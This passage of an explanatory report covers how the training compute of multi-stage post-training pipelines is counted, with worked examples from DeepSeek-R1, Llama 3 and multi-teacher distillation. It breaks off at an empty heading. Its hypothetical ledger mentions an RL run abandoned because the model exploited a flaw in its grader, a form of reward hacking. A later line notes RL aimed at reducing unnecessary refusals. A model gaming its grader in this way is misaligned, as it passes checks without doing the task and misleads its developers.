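# Counting the compute of multi-stage post-training and experimental reinforcement learning runs

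## What is post-training, and what is being counted?

Post-training is the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. It turns a system that can only continue a document into one that answers questions, writes working code or reasons through a mathematics problem. Researchers measure this work by counting arithmetic operations, and the count for a whole model is its training compute. Governments use training compute to set legal thresholds, and analysts use it to compare developers. The count was fairly easy to state when a model came out of one large run. A present-day reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, comes out of a series of runs, and its developer discards the results of many others. The total depends on how these runs are defined as counting or not, and a published figure may not come with that definition.

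### The stages of training

A model consists of numbers called parameters, or weights, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter continuation of pretraining on selected material such as code and mathematics. Post-training is all the training that comes after these stages.

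Post-training includes several methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training pushes it towards the kind of answer that people, or a model standing in for them, preferred to an alternative. In rejection sampling, the model generates many answers to each question, and the developer filters out the bad ones and trains on the rest. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, known as rollouts, a grader scores each one, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In RL with checkable rewards, the scores come from an automated test, such as comparing a final number with the known solution or running a program against test cases. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, either the text the teacher writes or the probabilities it assigns to each possible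 next token.

Sources divide up the training after pretraining in different ways. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes only two stages at the AI company Anthropic, pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL), and says RL teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RL with verifiable rewards as the three optimisation methods of post-training.

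Developers of reasoning models alternate these methods because each prepares the model for the next. RL can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, since a rollout must solve the problem to earn a reward. A first round of SFT on worked solutions therefore lifts the success rate above zero. RL then raises it further, but sometimes makes the answers hard to read. Rejection sampling collects the improved model's best answers, a new round of SFT teaches them in cleaner form, and another RL run starts from the resulting model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, was trained in this order. The standard recipe of 2022 had three steps, by Lambert's account, while those of 2026 involve training many specialist models and then combining their abilities in one.

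### Operations, GPU-hours and money

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, that chips perform during training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour, regardless of how many operations it performs. Multiplying GPU-hours by the price per GPU-hour gives the cost.

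There are two standard ways to estimate the FLOP. One starts from the model and its data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more. The formula is common enough that *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research post from the AI company Magic, simply labels the compute axis of its charts "6·N·D training FLOPs". For a model that routes each token through only some of its weights (a "mixture of experts"), only the parameters used for that token count. For an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters, pretrained on 1 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

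The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, performing 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. That assumes the chip runs at its peak throughout, which no real training run achieves because chips spend some of the time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful model arithmetic. At 30% utilisation, the same week yields about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

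The hardware formula can also be used in reverse to convert operations into GPU-hours and dollars. Denain and Wu (2026) do this for Chinese developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They assume Nvidia H800 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a utilisation of 15% to 35% in pretraining and SFT, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At 30% utilisation, the 6 × 10²² FLOP of the example take about 56,200 GPU-hours, which cost $112,000 at $2 an hour. Under the full range of assumptions, the cost varies from about $72,000 to $337,000, so a dollar figure gives only a rough estimate of the number of operations, even when the chip is known.

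### Why reinforcement learning is harder to count

Generating text doesn't adjust the weights, so it takes only about 2 of the 6 FLOP per parameter that training uses for each token. RL involves both generation and training. Suppose the 10-billion-parameter model writes 100 billion tokens of rollouts. Generating them takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and training on all of them takes 6 × 10²¹, for a total of 8 × 10²¹. Some recipes skip questions on which every answer received the same score, since the model can't learn from them which answers are better. If that removes half of the rollouts, training falls to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP while generation is unchanged, so generation's share of the total rises from 25% to 40%. Applying the pretraining formula to the training tokens alone would miss that 40%.

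Graders add to the compute when they are language models, as Lambert notes they often are for tasks without a checkable answer. Rollouts have also become long. A Microsoft AI chart that Lambert reproduces shows a median of 93 minutes for software engineering tasks in one production run, with 249 turns between the model and its environment.

Generation also uses chips inefficiently. A model writes one token at a time, and for each step the chip has to fetch the weights from memory, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. The value for utilisation is uncertain: Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% for RL in their main text, but 1% to 10% in the appendix that describes their simulation. At 10%, the RL run above takes about 22,500 GPU-hours. That is 40% of the pretraining run's GPU-hours, but the RL run uses only 13% as many operations. Both percentages are correct, but saying that RL took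 "40% of the compute" of pretraining could mislead a reader about the number of operations by a factor of three.

### Three totals for one model

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Readers could not tell at first whether the number covered only pretraining. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a later Twitter message clarified that the number included post-training and RL. As relayed in the post, that answer leaves unclear whether the number also includes teacher models, the generation of training data, or runs that Anthropic discarded.

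Three totals make the possible answers distinct:

- The **weight-lineage total** is the compute of every training run whose weights the released model inherits.
- The **contribution total** adds the compute that made the model's training data and trained its teachers.
- The **development total** adds everything else that went into the project: trial runs, searches for good settings, failures and abandoned models.

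A hypothetical project with five runs shows the difference. It uses the 10-billion-parameter model from above and assumes 30% utilisation for pretraining and SFT and 10% for RL.

| Run | FLOP (× 10²¹) | GPU-hours | First total to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the base model | 60 | 56,200 | Weight-lineage |
| RL on a copy of the base, to make a mathematics teacher that writes example solutions | 12 | 33,700 | Contribution |
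| SFT of the base on those solutions | 1 | 900 | Weight-lineage |
| RL on the SFT model, abandoned when the model learned to exploit a flaw in the grader | 19 | 53,400 | Development |
| RL on the SFT model with a repaired grader, giving the released model | 8 | 22,500 | Weight-lineage |

The released weights descend from the pretraining run, the SFT run and the last RL run, so the weight-lineage total is 69 × 10²¹ FLOP. The teacher supplied text but no weights, and including it gives a contribution total of 81 × 10²¹ FLOP. The teacher's own pretraining is already in the sum because it started from the same base. Adding the abandoned run gives a development total of 100 × 10²¹ FLOP. A developer could truthfully publish any of these three totals as the model's training compute.

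Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a widely used database of AI models, counts pretraining and post-training compute but not synthetic data generation, so its totals are close to weight-lineage totals. These can differ substantially from contribution totals. In a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind, the group notes that distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to run the teacher to produce its outputs, and to train the student. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model, though phi-4 is an extreme case.

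The final training run is the run, or chain of runs, that produced the released weights. The final-run share, *s*, is its compute divided by the development total, so the whole project used 1/*s* times as much compute as the final run. In the example, *s* is 69/100 and 1/*s* is 1.45. Including pretraining makes this factor much lower. For post-training alone, the released model accounts for 9 of 40 units, so the factor is 4.4.

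The result also depends on the unit. In GPU-hours, the final chain used 79,600 of about 166,700, which makes *s* 48% and the factor 2.1. Denain and Wu give the same caution about their own shares, which they measure in dollars. Research tends to run at lower utilisation than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between experiments, so a dollar spent on it buys fewer operations. The final run's share will then be lower in dollars than in FLOP.

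### Why the question arose

For several years, the choice between these totals mattered little for post-training. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. They recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning used so little compute and partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

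Reasoning models have increased the compute used for post-training. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. The score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, with additional training that probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute (o1 also uses more compute on each answer). Gains like this led developers to use more compute for reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates that this compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) likewise puts the increase in RL compute from o1 to its successor o3 at more than tenfold.

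Estimates of where this growth started differ. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts the RL training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model that DeepSeek trained without any SFT, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI puts it at one-fifth of pretraining compute. The lower figure appears to be a ratio of GPU-hours, since DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million GPU-hours for pretraining. But a difference in units does not explain the gap, because both figures could be right only if RL ran at more than five times the utilisation of pretraining, and RL is usually assumed to run at a fraction of pretraining's utilisation.

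Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are projections, and the shares cover all of the companies' compute, including experiments, so they do not show how compute is divided for any one model. The same trend may hold within single models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used small models and chess to fit a formula for the best division of a fixed compute budget, and found that RL's share should rise as the budget grows. This finding comes from extrapolating the formula to budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP, which are far below those of commercial models.

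At least one commercial model already gets most of its compute after its original pretraining. Composer 2.5, which the coding company Cursor released in May 2026, started from the open weights of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to *Model Drop* (2026), 85% of the total compute went into Cursor's post-training and RL. That share probably includes some further pretraining on code, which Cursor also did for the previous version. The remaining 15% would be Moonshot's work, which still counts toward Composer's weight-lineage total.

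## How is the compute of a pipeline with alternating stages added up?

To add up the compute of such a pipeline, an analyst needs to know which checkpoint each stage started from and what it passed to the next stage. Sometimes the next stage continues training the same weights, and sometimes it takes only text that the earlier model wrote, and the developer discards the weights. The weight-lineage total depends on this difference, which a summary such as "SFT, then RL, then SFT, then RL" doesn't show.

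DeepSeek-R1 is a good example because DeepSeek has published the starting points and many of the costs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the pipeline. The supplement to the version later published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives the costs.

### From the base model to R1

The pipeline starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek had already trained this base into an ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3. It used the chat model to write, edit and judge some of R1's training data, but R1 inherits no weights from it.

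DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model. The run had 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Its algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), generates several answers to a question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. The older method, PPO, also trains a second network, usually of similar size, to predict the scores. GRPO omits that network but still runs a frozen reference copy of the model over every rollout to limit how far the trained model drifts. This adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the 8 used for generation and training.

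**Cold-start SFT.** R1-Zero solved problems well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek gathered thousands of questions, had R1-Zero answer each several times, and kept the correct, readable answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base, not R1-Zero, on these examples to produce a checkpoint it calls Dev1.

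**Reasoning RL.** Starting from Dev1, DeepSeek ran RL on mathematics, code, science and logic questions with checkable answers. This produced Dev2.

**Rejection sampling.** DeepSeek sampled several answers from Dev2 to each of a large set of reasoning questions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, some of them reused from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. The final set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens.

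According to the *Nature* supplement, both SFT stages fine-tuned V3-Base for two to three epochs (passes through the data). DeepSeek therefore started the 800K SFT from the base model rather than from Dev2, and the resulting checkpoint, Dev3, has none of the weight changes made in the reasoning RL.

**Final RL.** Dev3 went through another 1,700 steps of RL, which added rewards for helpful and harmless answers. The result was R1.

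Some accounts of R1 describe the 800K SFT differently. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes this stage as continuing from the RL checkpoint. DeepSeek's statement is better evidence because it appears alongside that stage's learning rates and batch size.

### What the restart does to the totals

R1's weights come from the pretraining of V3-Base, the 800K SFT and the final RL. The weight-lineage total therefore leaves out R1-Zero, the cold-start SFT and the reasoning RL, although DeepSeek developed R1's well-known long reasoning in these stages. If DeepSeek had continued training from Dev2, the total would include the cold-start SFT and the reasoning RL, even though DeepSeek would have used the same amount of compute.

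The contribution total doesn't depend on the restart. It includes Dev2's training because Dev2 generated most of the examples in the 800K SFT. It also indirectly includes R1-Zero's training, because R1-Zero generated the examples that trained Dev1, and Dev1 became Dev2. The total is well defined only if the analyst traces the data back to its origin. An analyst who stops at Dev2, the immediate teacher, will miss R1-Zero, the most expensive item in DeepSeek's published post-training costs.

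Developers still use pipelines of this type. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the recipe for MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft announced in June 2026, as closer to R1's than to DeepSeek's latest. The model's developers trained three specialists with RL, used SFT on the specialists' written reasoning to combine what they had learned, and finished with another RL run. The weight-lineage total depends on which checkpoint that SFT stage started from, as it does for R1.

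### The published costs

The *Nature* supplement lists three costs, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. R1-Zero used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours and $202,000. Creating the SFT datasets took 5,000 GPU-hours and cost $10,000. R1 used the same 512 chips for about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours and $82,000. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000. DeepSeek also describes the R1 phase as "about 4 days", which would be 96 hours and 49,000 GPU-hours, so the true figure for R1 could be about a fifth higher.

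The ledger below combines these costs with those of the base model, from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

| Stage | Starts from | Later stages take | GPU-hours | First total to include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and context extension | New weights | Weights (V3-Base) | 2,783,000 | Weight-lineage |
| DeepSeek-V3's own post-training | V3-Base | Text and judgements | 5,000 | Contribution |
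| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Text | 101,000 | Contribution |
| Creating the SFT datasets | Several models | Text | 5,000 | Contribution |
| Cold-start SFT | V3-Base | Weights (Dev1) | Part of R1's 41,000, or unpublished | Contribution |
| Reasoning RL | Dev1 | Text (from Dev2) | Part of R1's 41,000, or unpublished | Contribution |
| 800K SFT | V3-Base | Weights (Dev3) | Part of R1's 41,000 | Weight-lineage |
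| Final RL | Dev3 | Released weights | Part of R1's 41,000 | Weight-lineage |
| Trials on a 30-billion-parameter model | Not stated | Experience only | Unpublished | Development |

The biggest gap is that DeepSeek doesn't say which stages the 41,000 GPU-hours for R1 cover. It attributes them to "the training phase of DeepSeek-R1", which may mean all four stages after R1-Zero or only the last two.

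A rough calculation doesn't settle whether the 41,000 GPU-hours include the reasoning RL run. The 800K SFT processed 4.3 billion tokens per epoch, or 8.6 to 12.9 billion in all. At the rate of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, the SFT would have taken about 1,600 to 2,300 GPU-hours. R1-Zero averaged 9.75 GPU-hours per step, and at that rate the 1,700 steps of the final RL would have taken about 16,600. That leaves about 22,000 GPU-hours, enough for a reasoning RL run of about 2,300 steps. But the final RL could also have used nearly all of the 41,000 by itself, at about 23 GPU-hours per step, which is more than twice R1-Zero's average but plausible if the answers were much longer.

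The post-training part of the weight-lineage total is therefore about 19,000 GPU-hours if R1's figure covers all four stages, and 41,000 if it covers only the last two. The post-training part of the contribution total is at least 152,000 GPU-hours, made up of the 147,000 in DeepSeek's table and 5,000 for the post-training of DeepSeek-V3. Counting only the runs whose weights survive would miss between 73% and 88% of the known post-training compute. With pretraining included, the contribution total is about 2.94 million GPU-hours and the weight-lineage total is 2.80 to 2.82 million, a difference of only 4% to 5%.

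### What the $294,000 covers

The published total for DeepSeek-R1 leaves out the base model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* treats the DeepSeek-V3 run as R1's pretraining and puts its cost at about $5.3 million. Including the extension to longer contexts, the base model cost about $5.57 million at $2 per GPU-hour, 19 times the total in the R1 table.

News coverage sometimes left unclear what DeepSeek's $294,000 training cost included. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips, but those hours account for only $82,000. Most of the $294,000 was the cost of R1-Zero.

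The table also omits several smaller items. DeepSeek ran preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips. It trained two reward models (models that score answers), one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. It used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write test cases for programming problems. The *Nature* supplement also describes ablations and unsuccessful attempts without giving their compute. The reward models and test cases helped to train R1, so their compute would go into a full contribution total. The preparatory experiments, ablations and unsuccessful attempts belong only in the development total.

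The 147,000 GPU-hours in the R1 table are 5.3% of the GPU-hours used for the base model. The share is smaller in FLOP because RL has lower utilisation. V3-Base was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10% utilisation, the R1 GPU-hours amount to about 5.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.6% of the pretraining compute.

The chip-hours also help in judging the conflicting estimates for R1-Zero. Epoch AI's figure of one-fifth of pretraining compute is almost certainly too high. It would be about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the 512 chips could have performed only 3.6 × 10²³ in 198 hours, even at the full peak speed that Denain and Wu assume. Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers doubles the peak, but the chips would still have had to sustain about 90% of it, far more than RL achieves in practice.

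### The cost of rejected answers

Rejection sampling uses compute on answers that never reach the training set. Suppose that each answer costs *c* to generate and that a share *a* of answers pass the check. Generating *n* answers costs *n* × *c* and yields *n* × *a* examples, so:

cost per kept example = cost per sample ÷ acceptance rate

Each kept example takes as much compute as 2 samples at an acceptance rate of 50%, 10 samples at 10%, and 100 samples at 1%. If a language model checks the answers, the compute it uses per answer counts toward the compute per sample.

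R1's dataset has about 627,000 reasoning examples, averaging about 6,470 tokens each. Generating one answer of that length takes 2 × 37 billion × 6,470, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The table assumes that rejected answers are as long as kept ones and that generation runs at 10% utilisation.

| Acceptance rate | Samples per kept example | FLOP to generate all samples | GPU-hours | Generation relative to two epochs of SFT, in FLOP |
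|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 1,700 | 0.3 times |
| 10% | 10 | 3 × 10²¹ | 8,400 | 1.7 times |
| 1% | 100 | 3 × 10²² | 84,000 | 17 times |

Training on a kept example for two epochs takes six times as many FLOP as generating one sample, so generation uses more compute than training when fewer than one in six samples are accepted. Counting only the tokens in the final dataset would give a reasonable estimate at a 50% acceptance rate, but would miss nearly all of the compute at 1%.

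DeepSeek has not published its acceptance rate, but it can be roughly estimated from the 5,000 GPU-hours published for data creation. If all of those hours went into generating the reasoning examples, the rate was about 34% at 5% utilisation, 17% at 10% and 8% at 20%. The true rate was probably higher, because some of the hours must have gone into the other data. At 10% utilisation, a rate of 1% would have required about 17 times the published GPU-hours.

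The acceptance rate depends on every filter, not only on correctness. DeepSeek also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. If 40% of answers are correct and half of those pass the readability filters, the acceptance rate is 20%.

Averaging success rates across questions underestimates how many samples a developer needs to generate. Suppose a developer wants one good answer to each of two questions, and the model succeeds 50% of the time on the easy one and 1% of the time on the hard one. The expected number of samples is 2 + 100 = 102, or 51 per kept answer. The average of the two rates is 25.5%, which would imply only about 4 samples per kept answer. The correct rate is the number of kept answers divided by the number generated, which here is about 2%. Even a small dataset of hard problems can therefore take a lot of compute to generate.

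### Avoiding double counting

Adding up the stages of a pipeline can also overcount compute, and the largest error comes from counting the training of a shared checkpoint more than once. DeepSeek started the chat model, R1-Zero, the cold-start SFT and the 800K SFT separately from V3-Base. The complete training history of each branch includes the base's 2.78 million GPU-hours, so adding the four histories would give more than 11 million GPU-hours for pretraining that DeepSeek performed once. Listing each run once and recording only the new training in each branch avoids this error. The same applies to specialist teachers, such as those in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which all start from one base checkpoint.

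The compute used to generate a reused dataset also counts only once, but every training run on it counts. DeepSeek used its 800,000 examples to train R1 and then to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. A total for all seven models should include generating the examples once and all seven training runs. Each repeated epoch likewise adds training compute but no generation compute.

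Listing each checkpoint separately avoids a circular count of the compute for DeepSeek-V3 and R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the reasoning examples in V3's SFT came from an internal R1 model, which existed before V3. The released R1 came after V3 and learned partly from data V3 generated. If the two R1 models share one entry, V3's total includes R1's and R1's includes V3's, so the sum never ends. Neither set of published costs lists the internal model's compute, and the 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training are probably too few to include it.

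Training steps discarded in a rollback should be listed separately. When training becomes unstable, the developer may restore an earlier checkpoint and continue from there. Suppose a planned run of 1,000 steps goes wrong at step 600, and the developer returns to step 400 and then finishes the run. The chips perform 1,200 steps, but only 1,000 shape the final weights. The other 200 belong in the development total but not in the weight-lineage total. Of the two standard methods of estimating FLOP, multiplying parameters by the tokens of the completed run leaves out the discarded steps, while multiplying chips by time includes them. An analyst who starts from chip-hours and then adds an allowance for rollbacks will count those steps twice. DeepSeek reports no rollbacks in the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, so the problem doesn't arise there.

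### An earlier pattern: Llama 3's six rounds

Repeated rounds of post-training are older than reasoning models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds for Meta's Llama 3 models, the largest of which had 405 billion parameters. In each round, Meta collected new human preferences and trained a reward model on all the preferences gathered so far. It sampled several answers to each question, typically 10 to 30, usually from the previous round's best model, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. It then ran SFT, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without generating rollouts during training. Meta also explored PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better.

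Keeping one answer out of every 10 to 30 means an acceptance rate of 3% to 10%, regardless of the answers' quality. Meta more than doubled the speed of this sampling by managing the chips' memory better. A speedup like this roughly halves the GPU-hours but doesn't change the FLOP.

Meta describes SFT as fine-tuning the pretrained model, which suggests that every round started from that model, though Meta doesn't say so. If so, the weights from the first five rounds were discarded, as with Dev2, and only their data was kept. The weight-lineage total would then include one round of SFT and DPO, while the contribution total would include all six rounds and the sampling between them.

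Meta's pipeline has a complication that R1's doesn't, because at each stage Meta averaged the weights of models from experiments with different data or settings. If a run's weights went into the released average, that run belongs in the weight-lineage total, even though Meta began it as an experiment.

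## What counts when several models are combined into one, or one base yields several?

Meta averaged variants of one model. Several developers now train a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or web search, and then combine their abilities in a single model. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* gives two main reasons for the change. When one RL run covers many domains, gains in one eventually bring losses in another. Training specialists separately also lets different teams work at the same time. Developers usually combine the specialists by distillation, so the released model doesn't inherit the specialists' weights, and its weight-lineage total can leave out most of the post-training compute.

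### How multi-teacher on-policy distillation works

The commonest method in the 2026 recipes is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). "On-policy" means that the student learns from answers it wrote itself, not from answers the teachers wrote. The method has four steps:

1. The developer makes each teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the model on examples from one domain and then running RL with that domain's questions and graders.
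2. The student, which has usually had some post-training of its own, receives a question and writes an answer.
3. The teacher for that domain reads the answer and computes, at each position, how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token.
4. The training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The gap between the two models at one position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a sum over all possible next tokens:

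gap = Σ student's probability × log (student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

Suppose only two tokens are plausible. The student gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the teacher gives them 50% each. The gap is 0.19, and it would be zero if both models gave the same probabilities. Developers often estimate the gap from the one token the student generated. The score is log (0.5 ÷ 0.8), or −0.47, if that was the first token, and training makes it less likely. For the second token, the score is +0.92, and training makes it more likely.

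If teacher and student are the same size, each token takes about 10 FLOP per parameter: 2 for the student to generate it, 2 for the teacher to process it and 6 to train the student. The teacher therefore accounts for 20% of the distillation run's compute. It also runs efficiently, because it processes a finished answer all at once instead of generating one token at a time.

### What the developers did

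The table gives the main figures for four models from 2026. The pretraining FLOP come from the standard formula.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Pretraining and mid-training tokens | FLOP | Specialists | Method of combining them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 15 billion | About 26 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | About six | MOPD |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | More than ten | MOPD |
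| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | More than ten | Two rounds of MOPD |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 35 billion | 33.6 trillion | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | Three | SFT, then RL |

The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced MOPD with MiMo-V2-Flash in January. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a general SFT stage, then separate RL runs for the specialists, then distillation. Not every teacher needed its own training run. On the 12 benchmarks for which Xiaomi lists the best teacher, it was an RL specialist for six, an SFT model for one and the student itself for five. Using the student as its own teacher, to preserve what it already does well, adds some compute for scoring but none for training. Multiplying the number of domains by the compute used to train one specialist would therefore overstate the total.

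DeepSeek combined six specialists into its V3.2 model by SFT on their outputs, followed by a single RL run on mixed tasks. For V4, it replaced the mixed RL run with MOPD, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains. Each specialist went through SFT and then RL, and DeepSeek trained further specialists with different limits on reasoning length. During MOPD, DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, because estimates from single tokens are noisy and can make training unstable. This mostly increases memory use. The teacher still processes each token once, and DeepSeek calls the extra computation negligible.

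*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes the most elaborate pipeline of the four. The student went through SFT and a broad RL run before the first round of distillation. NVIDIA then trained new teachers from the improved student, kept some of the old ones, and distilled them all in a second round. The software engineering teacher started from the base model, the office-work teacher from the SFT checkpoint, and the instruction-following teacher from the RL checkpoint. The competitive programming teacher came from a further RL run on the general reasoning teacher, so the reasoning teacher's training counts once for both. If a teacher was used in both rounds, its training counts once and its scoring counts twice.

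The three accounts of MOPD give no GPU-hours or FLOP for the teachers, but Nemotron's allow a partial estimate. NVIDIA fine-tuned the general reasoning teacher on 40 billion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining compute. Each distillation step used 1,024 answers of up to 192,000 tokens and took at most about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the teacher's scoring. SFT for this one teacher therefore took as much compute as at least 120 distillation steps, not counting the teacher's RL.

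Chip counts are useful only with a duration. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports using 128 nodes of GB200 chips for distillation of a later model. If each node has four chips, as in the racks NVIDIA used for Ultra, that is 512 chips, or about 12,300 GPU-hours per day.

The Chinese developer Z.ai trained GLM-5 with RL first on reasoning, then on tool use, then on general behaviour. Each stage continued from the last, so all of them belong in the weight-lineage total. Because Z.ai also distilled across stages, Yumo Xu, a researcher who compared the recipes, counts GLM-5 as a case of MOPD. But when the teachers are earlier checkpoints of the same model, their training is already in the weight-lineage total, so only their scoring adds compute.

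Microsoft combined its specialists by using SFT to train one student on their answers. The three specialists in *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) covered science and mathematics, coding and tool use, and helpfulness and safety. According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, the RL run after the SFT aimed to reduce unnecessary refusals and improve safety and style. With this method, the specialists have to generate whole answers, including the ones that the developer rejects. However, the resulting dataset can train several students, while MOPD needs new answers and new scoring for each student.

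### Ten teachers and one student

An invented example shows how much the total depends on how the teachers are counted. It uses the earlier 10-billion-parameter model, whose pretraining took 60 × 10²¹ FLOP. The developer makes ten teachers. Training each one takes 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, for SFT on 5 billion tokens and RL on 40 billion tokens of rollouts. The student goes through SFT on 10 billion tokens, then generates 30 billion tokens for the teachers to score.

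| Work | FLOP (× 10²¹) | Running total | Running total without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 60.0 | 60.0 | – |
| Student's SFT | 0.6 | 60.6 | 0.6 |
| Student's writing and training during distillation | 2.4 | 63.0 | 3.0 |
| Teachers' scoring | 0.6 | 63.6 | 3.6 |
| Training of the ten teachers | 35.0 | 98.6 | 38.6 |

Post-training took 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP if only the student counts. Adding teacher inference raises the total to 3.6 × 10²¹, and adding teacher training raises it to 38.6 × 10²¹, nearly 13 times the student's own figure. The teacher's scoring belongs in the weight-lineage total because it happens inside the student's run and supplies the training signal, as a grader does in RL. The weight-lineage total is then 63.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the contribution total is 98.6 × 10²¹.

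Adding more teachers increases the compute for training them but not necessarily the compute for scoring. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model with twelve specialists, explains that each question goes to exactly one teacher, so the compute for scoring depends on the number of answers and not on the number of teachers. If all ten teachers in the example read every answer, scoring would take 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOP instead of 0.6 × 10²¹. DeepSeek's software sorts the training samples by teacher, which suggests one teacher per sample, although its formula adds up the student's gap to every teacher, which could mean that they all read every answer.

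There is a good argument for counting the teachers' training in full. MiMo-V2-Flash's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 89.3 to 94.1 during distillation, about level with its best teacher's 93.9. Counting only the student's run would attribute that improvement to a stage that used little compute, when it came largely from the teacher's RL. Distillation can also transfer much less, as when Nemotron 3 Ultra recovered only 17% of its teacher's advantage on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. All of that teacher's training compute still belongs in the contribution total, because the total measures the compute that went into a model, not how much the model gained from it.

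### Teachers from other companies

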